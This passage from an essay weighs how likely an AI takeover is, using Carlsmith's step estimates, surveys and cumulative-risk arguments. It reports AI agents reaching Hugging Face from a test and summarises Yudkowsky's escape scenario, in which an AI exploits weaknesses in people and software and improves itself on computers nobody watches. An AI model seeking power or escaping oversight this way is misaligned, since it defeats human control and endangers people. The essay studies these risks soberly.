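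The events of July 2026 count against this position but do not refute it. Slow adoption protects the public from products that businesses have not yet installed, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, before the main model had any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary monitoring and tighter limits on access would have stopped the attack. But companies would have to pay for these precautions while competing with others that may not. The essay also leaves out military AI, where a government may be least willing to wait for habits and institutions to adapt.

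## How likely a takeover is, and what inevitability would require

People have ways to prevent a takeover but may not use them, so a takeover is neither impossible nor certain. The best-known attempt to estimate its probability step by step is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which roughly means an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

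### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same steps to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
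|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
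| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

A takeover requires only the first five steps, which have a combined probability of 5.4% by Carlsmith's estimates. The sixth step is more an ethical question than a forecast.

Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and prompt some response, so he did not give the fourth step a higher probability. The fifth step is a big jump from the fourth, because the world could still deal with the cause after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost.

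Small changes to the inputs can change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like his new employer would destroy humanity's future. This later figure has no 2070 deadline, so it is not directly comparable to the earlier one.

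Two of Carlsmith's estimates also now look too low. AI agents now do research and break into computers at a level few people can match, and companies compete to sell them, so the first two steps look close to certain in December 2026. If both were certain, his other four estimates would give an overall probability of about 10%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers on the steps in Carlsmith's argument for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Because he used the same steps, his result supports Carlsmith's estimate less than a fully independent one would.

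### Dung's four premises

Thorstad, who doubts that most capable agents would seek catastrophic power, also cites a related argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung concludes more bluntly that humanity will permanently lose its power by 2100. His argument has four substantive premises: people will be able to build AI capable of a takeover by then; if they can, someone will; some of that AI will be misaligned; and some of the misaligned AI will try to take over. A fifth premise, that the attempt succeeds, is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of a takeover only if it would succeed whenever it tried.

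This definition puts the hardest question in the first premise. Anything people could do to defeat a rebel system, such as using other AI systems against it, becomes a reason to doubt that AI will ever be "capable" in Dung's sense. He supports the premise by citing the rapid growth of AI abilities and AI's advantages in speed, stamina and ease of copying. Those are good reasons to expect AI to be a formidable opponent, but not to expect it to win every time.

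Dung invites readers to assign a probability to each of his four premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. A reader who assigns 80% to each gets a combined probability of 41%, and one who assigns 90% gets 66%. He regards such totals as a lower bound, since someone might also release a dangerous AI on purpose. But he recommends alignment research, regulation and international cooperation, so he thinks people can still influence the outcome.

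### How a chain of steps can mislead

If the chance of each of five independent steps rose from 80% to 95%, the chance of all five happening would rise from 33% to 77%. For that overall chance to reach 90%, each step would need a chance of almost 98%.

The result changes if the steps are not independent. Suppose all five steps happen if governments ignore the danger, and none happen otherwise. If there is an 80% chance that governments ignore it, each step has an 80% chance, and so does the full set of five. Now suppose instead that exactly one step fails in every possible future, and each is equally likely to fail. Each step still has an 80% chance, but all five never happen together. An 80% chance per step is therefore compatible with any chance of all five from 0% to 80%.

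Carlsmith's method avoids this problem in principle, because each of his estimates assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine that they have. The superforecasters' six answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the gap may be statistical, since multiplying the group's median answers doesn't always give the median of its members' totals.

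Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the risk above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He thought the steps should list what survival requires, rather than what disaster requires. For example, if survival needs a solution to alignment, its use by every leading developer, and governments that keep it in use, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster. The estimate can therefore rise or fall depending on which outcome is broken into steps. Carlsmith tested his result by compressing the argument into three steps and again got about 5%, though he acknowledged that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

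A single chain of events also omits other routes to a takeover. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to one, the chance that at least one would do so is 27%. Gradual disempowerment is one such route, and it requires neither weapons nor a machine that seeks power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that "gradual" could mean only a handful of years.

### What surveys have found

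Many of the figures people quote come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The organizers ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

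Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about distant disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a fair complaint about priorities, but it does not show that the 5% estimate is too high.

*Views on AI Existential Risk* mainly describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend such events are probably already worried, and the organizers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question.

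Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster said 2.1% and the median AI expert 12%. The two groups were supposed to argue about their differences, but one participant said in a comment on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters that they barely did.

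The Forecasting Research Institute also used the 10% threshold in a later survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The threshold does not measure takeover, since a flash war between automated armies could pass it and leave people in charge, and a bloodless takeover would not reach it.

Experts also worry about dangers other than machines seizing power. In a late 2025 study, experts chose their top three concerns from 24 AI risks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5%, and people could cause either one using machines that obey them.

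Polls of the public often measure what people think should happen rather than what they expect to happen. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a 2025 poll by the website Live Science in which 46% of readers wanted AI development halted because of existential risks. Readers who choose to vote are not a representative sample, and someone might want a halt whether they think the risk is 1% or 90%.

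The newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (16 November 2026), put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing that includes a great deal of argument about this question.

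### Why the answers differ so much

Estimates of the risk vary partly because they don't all measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, which might include a war or a dictatorship. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 46%. In 2023 he gave that figure for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

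Some figures also depend on a condition that headlines can easily omit. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the chance of neither happening were 40%, and the risk were 5% otherwise, the overall risk would be (0.4 × 70%) + (0.6 × 5%) = 31%.

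Differing views about the speed of AI progress explain less of the disagreement over takeover risk than one might expect. The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's first three steps were more likely than he did, and disagreed with him mainly about whether failures would grow into disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to manage 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

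*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which compared sceptics with worried people, also found that the two groups did not strongly disagree about progress in many AI capabilities. The worried group would learn most from developments in alignment, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or a demonstration of harmful power-seeking. The attack on Hugging Face partially demonstrates such power-seeking, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

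Individual experts are unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A whole panel can also be wrong in the same direction. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026.

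These figures are estimates rather than measured frequencies, because nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved much sooner, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to 2100. Even a century without a takeover would not settle the dispute. That outcome would have a 95% chance if the risk is 5% and a 50% chance if it is 50%, so it would favour the lower estimate by less than two to one.

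The surveys show that many well-informed people take the danger seriously. A 5% chance of permanently losing control would justify expensive precautions, but the surveys cannot establish that the chance is 5%.

### Whether enough time makes a takeover certain

One argument for inevitability holds that any risk of takeover, however small, becomes a certainty if people run it for long enough. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding a takeover for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. Over 500 years it is more than 99%.

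The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If the risk is instead 1% a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the total risk is 9.6% after one decade and 14% after two, and it never passes about 18%. The total approaches certainty only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and here that sum never exceeds 20%.

Even a risk that meets that condition can be unimportant in practice. If the yearly risk were 1% in the first year, half that in the second, a third in the third and so on, a takeover would be mathematically certain in the end. But the total risk would be about 5% after a century and 13% after a million years.

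The argument relies on a takeover being permanent, whereas people have to avoid one every year. But people might also find a permanent solution, such as a reliable alignment method that everyone adopts. If each year brings a 1% chance of a takeover and a 4% chance of such a solution, and whichever comes first rules out the other, the chance that a takeover ever happens is 20%.

The forum post *My p(doom)* gives a reason to think the yearly risk can fall. According to the post, a series of serious but limited incidents has drawn a response from companies and governments, whereas many safety researchers had feared that AI would go from harmless to unstoppable without warning. As of early December 2026, though, much of the response consists of proposals.

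Carlsmith also expected high-profile failures to prompt corrections, including product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He warned that these might not be enough if AI improved very fast or if safe systems were less competitive than risky ones. Misaligned systems might also behave well until they could resist openly with little danger to themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing to build superintelligence would weaken safety practices, so a race between countries could even increase the yearly risk.

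*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that sceptics and worried people disagreed less about longer periods. This suggests that some sceptics doubt a disaster will come soon more than they doubt it will ever come. For them too, much depends on whether people can reduce the yearly risk quickly enough. Anyone who argues that time makes a takeover inevitable has to show that people cannot do this.

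### The claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Soares can sound as if they think a takeover is inevitable. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

They argue that training could produce aims nobody intended. They compare it to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it contains energy, but people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence with equally unforeseen aims would want the world's resources for itself, and people would die because they were in its way or because it did not care about them. Developers would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on the first one able to kill everyone.

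*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into separate premises, includes Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape. In his account, the AI trains on computers connected to the internet, exploits weaknesses in people and software, and reaches computers that nobody watches closely. There it improves itself until it can kill everyone. The attack on Hugging Face makes the first part more believable, but nothing in the public record of that attack shows agents secretly making themselves more intelligent.

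The claim is stronger than the evidence for it. An AI's aims can be unpredictable without being deadly, and an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep those people alive. The point about the first attempt is harder to answer, because no test on a weaker system can prove that a method will work on a much stronger one.

Even if the claim were certainly true, it would apply only if somebody built such a system. If the chance of that is 50%, the risk of extinction by this route is also 50%, and if nobody builds one, the risk is zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's own estimate of doom at over 95%, so he presumably expects somebody to build one. But he could expect that and still believe that people are able to choose not to.

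Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. Researchers at MIRI have also drafted a treaty to that end, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that avoiding extinction would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate, which would be pointless to propose if extinction were unavoidable.

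Carlsmith gives much lower estimates but sees the same way to avoid the danger. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says there is a "clear solution to this problem in principle", which is for nobody to develop superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim supports inevitability only if somebody will build superintelligence with present methods whatever anyone else does, and they wrote their book hoping that this is false.
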